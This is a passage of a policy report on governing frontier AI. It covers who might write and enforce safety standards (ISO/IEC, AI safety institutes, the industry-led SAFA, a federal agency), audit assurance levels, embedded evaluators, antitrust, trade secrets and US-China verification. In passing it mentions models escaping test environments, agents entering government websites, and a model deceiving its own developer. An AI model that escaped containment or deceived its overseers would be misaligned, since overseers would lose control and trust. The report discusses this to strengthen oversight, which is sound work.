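The Common Criteria are probably the closest precedent, because they deal with software, deliberate attackers and expert judgement. They are also the least encouraging precedent for the upper tiers. Their members agreed on a vocabulary, profiles and basic tests, but stopped accepting one another's verdicts once those depended on the evaluator's skill. Proposals for frontier AI need that acceptance most for the most powerful models, where evaluators have to judge whether a system is hiding something and a government may regard the model as a military asset.

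## Who would write the standard and check that it is met?

Verdicts on the most powerful AI models will depend on the evaluator's judgement, so it matters who employs the evaluators and who writes the rules they apply. One body can do both, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for American aircraft. In American accounting, by contrast, one body writes the rules and private firms check company accounts against them.

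### Five candidates

Whoever writes a standard for frontier AI has to understand the models, revise the rules as the models change, resist pressure from the developers and get them to comply. The rough comparison below suggests that none of the five main candidates would do all four well.

| Candidate | Expertise | Speed | Independence from developers | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Broad, but less direct experience of frontier models | Slow | Moderate, since national bodies vote but companies supply many of the experts | None until a law or contract requires the standard |
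| National AI safety institutes | Strong, from testing frontier models | Fast | High, though they often need developers to give them access | Usually none |
| Self-regulatory body under government oversight | Strong, if industry pays enough | Fast | Moderate | Strong, if a law backs it |
| Federal agency like the FAA | The agency would have to hire it | Moderate | High in law, lower if it relies on company staff | Strong |
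| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Strong | Fast | Low | Unclear |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI whose members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China. No other candidate has such broad membership, but an ISO standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication. A developer that replaced its model every ten weeks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1, would release about 15 new models in that time.

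National standards bodies can start sooner. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to help write a framework for the risks of the most advanced general-purpose systems. INCITS, the American standards committee that runs the work, also organises American participation in the ISO/IEC committee, so the framework could later become the basis of an international proposal.

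AI safety institutes have more direct experience with the models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that several bodies work on standards in parallel, with the institutes at the centre to keep the results consistent. The British AI Security Institute has a more modest role under its October 2026 plan, which is to develop good practice that formal standards could later adopt.

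The British approach lets engineers try a practice on real models before a committee writes it into a standard. If a method of isolating agents fails, they can replace it without waiting for an international vote. But a developer can ignore the practice without penalty until a legislature or regulator makes it compulsory, and the institute doesn't control when that happens.

Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body would have government backing from the start. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. According to TechCentral, independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on the AI body's board, and industry, the government and the open-source community would also be represented. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's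 *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

FINRA gets its power from the law. Nearly every American broker that deals with the public has to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules. FINRA can fine its members or expel them, which puts a broker out of business. An AI body with the same structure but no such law could only ask developers to cooperate.

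Dario Amodei proposed a federal agency in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June 2026. Under his plan, the government could block a dangerous model as the FAA grounds an unsafe aircraft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). Qualified third parties would carry out compulsory tests in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. OpenAI had published its own blueprint for federal rules on 2 June, the day after the White House's executive order on frontier models, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

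An agency would have the strongest legal position, but it would still need people who understood the models. The FAA lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its certification work because they know the aircraft best, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. A new AI agency would be tempted to do the same. It would also face considerable political obstacles. TechCentral reports that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the American regulator of food and medicines.

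A blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is meant to make a federal regulator easier to accept. The regulator would set standards with input from industry, government analysts and independent researchers, and could never lower a standard once it was set. The government could intervene if the rules did not yet address an imminent threat, but a court would promptly review the intervention. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on lowering standards protects against lobbying, but it could make a useless requirement hard to remove.

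### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

While Washington debated, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began to organise their own standards body. They were already discussing it before Amodei called for coordination in an essay on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

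The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

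As planned in September, SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how laboratories should carry out promises they have already made, and accredit independent auditors. This guidance and accreditation could be valuable even if SAFA never tests a model, because each laboratory currently interprets its own promises and buyers can't easily tell whether an auditor is competent.

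It was still undecided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests frontier models. According to 李, some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted more testing in addition to its work. The group had not decided how to divide the work or avoid duplication. Developers could face two sets of tests and would need to know which one counted if the results differed.

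Membership was also open. The organisers did not expect Meta and many open-source developers to be in the first round of assessments, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment, so its three founders could influence when a competitor came under the rules, possibly before that competitor had any say in them.

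The list of possible leaders included Krishnan, former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, investor David Friedberg and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The working group had not approached everyone on the list. Christiano's roles show how small this field is, since he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. He would know the subject extremely well, but he could be advising the author of the standard, a government tester and the owner of a company they both assess.

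No launch of SAFA had been confirmed by 4 December 2026. Archyde, a news aggregator, claimed that SAFA had launched, but no other outlet appears to have confirmed this.

The planned body, SAFA, is modeled on FINRA but lacks compulsory membership and a government agency above it, the two features that give FINRA its authority. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers have not been set out. If SAFA expelled a developer, the developer could probably go on selling its models as before. Customers or insurers could change that by insisting on SAFA's approval, but they would first have to trust SAFA.

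A separate government initiative may move faster than SAFA. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an accord with the Trump administration, and in December they agreed on dates to carry it out. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company will have until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before SAFA or anyone else has decided what qualifies an auditor.

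### What an outsider can see

Suppose a developer promises that its filter will stop all but one in 1,000 requests for help with weapons, and that it will report every escape from its test environments. A tester with an ordinary customer's account can check the first promise by sending thousands of requests, as long as the company gives the tester the same version as everyone else. The tester can't check the second promise this way, because an escape leaves no trace in the answers customers see.

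An auditor with access to internal records can compare the company's incident reports with its server logs and interview its engineers. This should expose an unreported escape, but only if the logs are complete, and perhaps months later. An evaluator who works inside the company every day might hear about the escape the same morning, in time to ask whether training should continue.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should have access to much more than a model's interface. Depending on the audit, this could include the model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. They want auditors to assess the whole company, because a company can cause harm with a model it has never released. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social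 effects such as addiction to AI.

A change to the software around a model can make an audit misleading within days. The paper therefore recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. In the example, the finding that the filter stops 999 requests in 1,000 would lapse as soon as the company changed the filter. Things that change more slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions, would need only periodic review.

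### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence their findings deserve, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors examine | What outsiders can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly information that the company provides | Something about the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
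| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Something about risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | More than at AAL-2, with greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same full range, with the least taken on trust | The company has not deceived the auditors in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

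Like the Common Criteria levels, AALs grade the evidence about a product rather than the product itself. A careful developer with an AAL-1 audit may be safer than a reckless one with an AAL-2 audit, but outsiders have less reason to believe that it is safe.

The scale also shows how far current auditing falls short of what the highest tiers of an international standard would need. A government relying on a rival country's audit would want to know that the developer had not lied, and only AAL-4 offers that assurance. But even AAL-4 covers only deception by the company, and an honest company can still be deceived by its own model.

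Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain from a rule that required more testing. They have not exaggerated what auditors can do, though, since they say that half the levels on their own scale are out of reach.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed permanently placing independent evaluators inside frontier companies. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that an organisation such as METR would have employee-like access to internal systems, training and safety practices. Its staff would check that the company followed its safety rules, report incidents as they happened and independently assess the model's behaviour. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for competitors, and Altman said OpenAI would match it, according to the news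 agency ANI.

Later commitments have involved more companies but are less specific about access. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed in November to permit some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed. The December deadline for external auditors covers both companies, but an "external auditor" could be someone based at the company permanently or someone who visits once a year. Amodei's proposals of 30 November would go further than any of these promises by legally requiring outside tests.

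Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. But those supervisors have legal powers, and the bank can't send them away. An evaluator invited by a company may have to choose between publishing an embarrassing finding and keeping access. A contract could help by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and letting the evaluator publish without the company's approval. Evaluators may also grow sympathetic to the people they work beside, so their employer should rotate them, as bank regulators do with their supervisors.

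### Capture by the companies that write the rules

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers who might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. It says developers have retreated from safety commitments over the past year. An industry body could set a weak standard even if its members act in good faith. If three companies have to agree on a test, they may settle on one that all of their current models pass.

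Supporters of self-regulation reply that few people outside the laboratories understand the systems well enough to write good rules. ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform the standards, so the dispute is over who makes the final decision. Hassabis would give independent experts a majority on the board, while ARI wants a government authority to set binding standards. Technical experts could combine the two proposals by drafting the tests for a public agency to approve, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules.

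A better-drafted standard may achieve little if nobody is compelled to follow it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the Basel Committee and similar bodies succeeded because ignoring their rules had consequences. When compliance is voluntary, he said in comments quoted by TechCentral, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". The Basel Committee has no power to penalise anyone, as its peer reviews show, but national supervisors can penalise banks, and SAFA does not yet have an equivalent of those supervisors.

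Government oversight brings a different risk of capture. TechCentral notes that it is unclear what would stop an American body from becoming a tool of the administration in office, and that Hassabis's plan gives African governments no voice on the board. Foreign governments might trust a test from such a body even less than one from the companies.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

Compliance costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. If an audit costs $5 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue on it, while one with $100 million spends 5%. Large companies could therefore support strict rules partly because their rivals can't afford them. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected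 to who was writing them.

Hassabis would address the cost objection by exempting start-ups and academic systems, and a capability threshold would have much the same effect. Either approach helps a small company only until it builds a model good enough to compete with the leaders, which is when the cost matters most. Public funding for a developer's first audit, or fees based on revenue, would reduce what small companies pay while keeping the requirement the same for everyone.

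Neither measure addresses Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. To address it, SAFA would have to give outsiders votes before setting its thresholds. Open-weight developers have a particular reason to want votes, because a standard written by companies that sell access to models on their own servers might require monitoring that open-weight developers can't do.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Holland & Knight says that courts treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal in itself, so a safety motive would probably not make it legal. When a restriction is part of legitimate cooperation, courts weigh the restriction's benefits against its harm to competition. An agreement between laboratories on how to test for hacking ability should therefore carry fairly low legal risk, while an agreement to release no more than two models a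 year would be very risky. An approval threshold is harder to classify because it is a safety rule that also delays products.

On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In September, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He was warning that companies could use the rules to keep competitors out.

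Other officials doubt that safety work needs an exemption. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The FTC and the Justice Department set a precedent in 2014, when they said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns.

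These assurances cover SAFA's work on incident reports and auditors better than they cover a limit on development. They also don't bind private parties, who could still sue. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver. A law imposing the limit would avoid much of the problem, since the companies would be obeying a regulator instead of agreeing with one another.

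### Trade secrets

An evaluator who can see how a laboratory trains its models could reveal methods worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information, under strict terms, to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers. For the most valuable secrets, a few members of the audit team could read documents on the company's premises under a tight confidentiality agreement. Boards and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted one.

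These precautions work better against theft than against evaluators carrying knowledge from one developer to another. An evaluator who has spent a year inside Anthropic will still remember its methods when starting at OpenAI. The paper recommends waiting periods between industry and audit jobs in both directions, and the same could apply to moves between two developers' audit teams. SAFA would also need to prevent its founders from ever seeing a competitor's confidential results.

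### Too few evaluators

The audits may not need many people. If seven frontier developers each released five versions a year, and each version took six people eight weeks to assess, the work would total 1,680 person-weeks, or about 37 full-time evaluators working 45 weeks a year. Permanent teams inside each company would add to this, but the total would probably still be in the low hundreds.

Evaluators need rare skills in biology, hacking or the inner workings of models, and the laboratories they would assess want to hire the same people at much higher pay. Waiting periods between jobs shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues suggest automating routine checks and having auditing organisations form consortia, so that each doesn't need every kind of specialist. They also propose an accreditation programme, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation for poor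 work. Their model is the American body that has supervised company auditors since the Enron accounting scandal.

Rapid growth could make the audits worse if inexperienced firms compete on price and leniency, particularly when developers choose and pay their own auditors. The paper calls for standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for other ways of paying auditors. Developers could, for instance, pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and pay them from it. SAFA could run such a fund only if its founders gave up control over who audited them.

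## Can governments agree on one standard?

No evaluator can work inside a laboratory for long if the government there objects. Inspectors won't get into DeepSeek through an agreement among American companies, or into OpenAI through a Chinese standard. One standard for all frontier models therefore needs the consent of the governments of the countries where the developers are based. In early December 2026, those governments still disagreed about whether there should be one.

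### The call of the 22 leaders

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Hindustan Times (2026) lists the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya among the 22 who endorsed it, along with the president of the European Commission. They want developers to accept compulsory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

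Their most ambitious request is for United Nations members to explore creating a new institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a system crosses a defined capability threshold. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the idea and said members should build on existing international mechanisms.

Requiring governments to meet when a model crosses a threshold is a much weaker rule than requiring approval. If a model in California crossed the threshold, ministers would meet to discuss it, and the developer could presumably continue training in the meantime. The weaker rule makes the call easier to sign, but governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and decide what happens after the meeting.

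The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. None of the seven frontier developers that Sexton counted in May was based in a country whose own leader had signed.

A year earlier, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of the leading laboratories, had asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The leaders' call came three months before that deadline and did not specify any red lines.

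### The American position

Before a G20 meeting that opened on 1 September, a White House official said that the United States would ask the other members not to create institutions for governing AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). A milder standard might not satisfy the American government, because it objects to new international bodies, whatever rules they might write. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

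President Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to an Associated Press report carried by La Nación, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

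Still, the administration accepts some controls on AI. In June, the Commerce Department's export-control order showed that it would use the law to stop a model. On 29 September, six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that set the December deadline for hiring outside auditors. The government seems less opposed to controlling AI than to sharing that control with other countries.

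More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to back an international effort to develop ways of managing the pace of automated AI research, though they did not ask for a pause. They argue that no single company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

### The Chinese position

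China is more willing to create new institutions. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai. Chinese standards officials published an AI safety framework in 2024 and a second version in 2025, which covers the danger of people losing control of AI. After the leaders' meeting in November 2026, the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi Jinping had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

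None of this commits China to a limit on capability. An organisation for cooperation might work mostly on spreading the technology, which some Chinese developers consider safer than restricting it. According to TechCentral, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, and he released his latest model openly.

Tang's argument is fairly strong for hacking. If every hospital can download a model that finds software flaws, each can repair its own systems, and no foreign government can cut off its access overnight. But criminals can download the model too, and they may be faster. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, since a country can't repair its population the way it repairs software. Tang is also speaking as the head of a company, and the Chinese government could decide to restrict open models if it saw them as a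 threat to itself.

### Britain's plan for a compact

Britain did not sign the call, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on something similar. He presented Britain as an "honest broker" on 22 September and promised global principles and standards, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). He wants to follow the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed on principles that each country then implemented.

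IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that Burnham hopes leaders will adopt a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that the agreement should ensure people can notice problems in an AI system and intervene. Developers would have to disclose risks and report incidents, and independent experts would assess how well they managed those risks. The public would also have to share in the benefits.

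Burnham's four safeguards are duties for developers and governments. They don't cap capability, so more countries could probably accept them. But he was responding to a warning about capability. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), had told him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain. They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

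Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the Manchester summit, but Britain has little power over the main developers and can mostly offer expertise. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, quotes an unnamed official who wants something close to a "coalition of the willing". Another person familiar with the plan said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Politico compared the plan with the coalition of the same name for Ukraine, whose plans for post-war security have not materialised after nearly two years. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

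### What the talks have produced

Talks between Washington and Beijing have gone further than most people would have expected from their public positions. In September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". China's foreign ministry kept its own wording but said it respected the American choice, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

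"Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses it for the whole technology. That disagreement is harmless in a plan to hold meetings, but a treaty would have to define what it covers. Depending on the definition, a limit on superintelligence could apply to no existing system or to every chatbot.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as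 China’s best option to contain chip row*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and didn't discuss how to define superintelligence. Other accounts describe a narrower result, so the phrase "minimum guardrails" needs confirmation.

Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to tell each other about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. It is less clear whether an agent that entered a government website and changed nothing would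 count. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

The G20 had produced less by 4 December because its leaders were not due to meet in Miami until the middle of the month. Britain's AI Security Institute was expected to publish proposed technical standards before the meeting. But Politico's sources expected Burnham to avoid any big move in Miami and to begin private talks instead.

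UN members voted in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. On the day of the leaders' call, Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already existed. Creating the institution the leaders asked for would require further negotiation among all UN members, including the two that matter most, which did not sign.

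### Who gives up what, and when

A limit set at today's frontier restricts the leading country immediately, but others only once they catch up. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and most of the strongest closed ones are American, so this is a rough indication of the gap between the two countries.

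Suppose an American developer scores 160 on a capability index in January and a Chinese one scores 156. Each gains one point a month, so the Chinese developer is four months behind. Their governments agree that nobody may go above 160.

| Month | American score without a limit | Chinese score without a limit | American score with a limit of 160 | Chinese score with a limit of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
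| January | 160 | 156 | 160 | 156 |
| March | 162 | 158 | 160 | 158 |
| May | 164 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| September | 168 | 164 | 160 | 160 |
| Next January | 172 | 168 | 160 | 160 |

The American developer has to stop in January. The Chinese developer continues as before until May, when it catches up. By the following January, the American developer has forgone 12 points and the Chinese developer 8, and the four-point difference equals the American developer's original lead.

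A higher limit postpones this but doesn't prevent it. At 166, the American developer would stop in July and the Chinese developer would catch up in November. Governments could slow both developers to half a point a month, which would preserve the four-point gap but commit the Chinese developer to staying behind. Because a ceiling favours the follower and a speed limit favours the leader, the two governments would probably argue about which to use before they got to the number.

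The order of events also makes it hard for China and the United States to trust each other. China could sign in January without giving anything up, then decide in May, when its developer had caught up with the American one, whether to comply. If it broke the agreement and nobody noticed for three months, its developer would reach 163 while the American one was still at 160. The United States would therefore want inspectors in China from the first day. China could object to admitting foreign inspectors four months before its developers reached the limit. If AI begins to speed up AI research, three months of undetected cheating would produce a larger lead.

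This explains much of what Fortune (2026) describes as a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. McGuire adds that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and a country that expects to be ahead in a year has less reason to accept a limit now.

But the example overstates the American loss in some ways. While its model stayed at 160, the American developer could still sell it, improve its safeguards and build data centres. The Chinese developer might also slow down if it had been learning from American models. Epoch's estimate covers only published models, and either country may have better unreleased ones.

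The United States would also keep its advantage in chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making them. If he is right, American developers could pull ahead again soon after a temporary limit ended. Knowing this, China could ask for access to chips in exchange for signing. But Washington announced new restrictions on chip exports in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the restrictions as a test of the improved relationship.

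### Checking a training run in another country

Inspectors could probably find a very large secret training run. Suppose a run requires 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice. With 30,000 chips, the run would take a little over three months and draw roughly 40 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide from satellites and power companies.

Inspectors would have more trouble telling what the chips were doing. A data centre used to answer customers' questions has the same chips and draws about as much power as one used to train a forbidden model. To tell them apart, an inspector would need access to the software or to reliable records of what each chip had run. And if better methods cut the computation needed tenfold, the developer could do the same work with 3,000 chips and 4 megawatts, in a building that looked like many others.

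The access inspectors would need to verify compliance could also be used for spying. An American inspector who could confirm that a Chinese laboratory was not training a banned model might also learn how it trained its permitted ones, and a Chinese inspector might learn the same at an American laboratory. Triolo sees a smaller version of this problem in the incident channel, which he expects to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

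Altman's proposed forum would reward compliance by making AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE. That might persuade a country with no frontier developer to join, but it offers little to China, which has its own models. SiliconANGLE also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still building up their arsenals. Rivals can therefore set up inspections during an arms race, though the agency began with civilian nuclear energy and did not inspect the two countries' weapons.

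### Military systems

A standard that covered armed forces would require governments to show rivals their military systems, but exempting them would leave out some of the most dangerous uses. Trump and Xi have discussed only how armies use AI. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions".

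His two statements don't match exactly, since an army makes many decisions that are not major. The agreement also leaves "involvement" largely undefined. An officer who approves 300 targets in an hour is involved in every decision, but has little influence on any of them because each gets only 12 seconds.

More importantly for a common standard, the agreement restricts how models are used but not how capable they are. Either country could build a military model far above any civilian limit as long as a person gave the final order. Its rival would then have good reason to exceed the limit too. Bessent similarly argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

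### The fear of a permanent hierarchy

Poorer countries worry that a threshold would keep the leading countries ahead. Suppose a limit of 160 took effect in 2027 and exempted models already in use. A country that started its own programme in 2030 would need international permission to reach a level that American companies had passed without it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar structure. It let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons and barred other members from acquiring them. India has never signed it.

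India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 that technology was concentrating opportunities and resources in a few hands. He wanted open-source models instead of exclusive ones, according to *India's message clear, trade should be trusted* (Mohan, 2025). In the same speech he proposed a global compact on AI, with effective human oversight and a ban on its use for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. The two requests could conflict, because a strict standard might forbid developers to publish the weights of the models India most wants to download.

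The leaders at Johannesburg also called for shared digital infrastructure and help for countries with little technical capacity. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* reports that the United States stayed away and declined to join their declaration. The present arrangement isn't neutral for countries with little technical capacity either. TechCentral points out that they depend on access that Washington can withdraw, as it did in June.

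However, poorer countries are not united against thresholds, since the leaders of South Africa and Kenya signed the September call. In it, the signatories ask for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted means of evaluation. A government with its own testers could check a claim that a model was too dangerous to share, instead of taking the word of the country that owned it. Employing testers would cost far less than building a frontier model, and it might do more to win support for a limit than a promise of equal treatment.

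### Why agreement might still be possible

AI accidents give rival governments a common interest even while they compete. A Chinese agent could get into foreign government websites by mistake, as OpenAI's agents did. Banks are also exposed. According to Stan, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers in September that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. A government gains from learning an hour sooner that a rival's agent has escaped, even if it trusts the rival on nothing else.

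A narrow agreement is also easier to reach than a broad one. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed in 2024 that different groups of countries handle different subjects. Like-minded states could agree on safety thresholds because they have similar values and attitudes to risk. The United States and China could begin with plans for responding to incidents, and a body open to everyone could work on subjects such as shared methods for interpreting models. The open body would be the most legitimate but the slowest.

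The paper was right about the incident channel, which the United States and China agreed to two years later. It was less right about the like-minded states, because it counted the United States among them, and the US government now opposes new bodies of any kind.

The G20's record, which optimists also cite, is weak evidence that governments can agree on one standard. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes a study of 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024, when countries as different as China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil held the presidency. None of the documents described AI in terms of competition or rivalry. But diplomats choose cooperative language because it commits them to nothing, and none of the documents required a government to restrict what companies do. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit less than two weeks after the article appeared.

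Making the rules conditional is more promising. Fortune reports that some experts favour a deal like nuclear arms control, with verification and constraints on both sides. The treaty could state that its limit takes effect only when the United States and China have both ratified it and inspectors are in place in both countries. Either government could then sign first without slowing its own developers, and neither would have to rely on the other's good intentions. They could also start with a measure that would do little harm if it failed, such as a shared test of whether AI systems help with biological weapons, and add a limit on training once the inspections had worked for a year.

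Ratification conditions can also prevent a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries and has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China never ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a looser condition. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough rich ones to account for 55% of rich countries' 1990 emissions. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, but it didn't limit American emissions. An AI treaty would face a more severe version of this problem. Requiring both leading countries to ratify a limit would give each a veto, but if the limit took effect without one of them, that country could continue alone.

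## Could compatible national standards do the same work?

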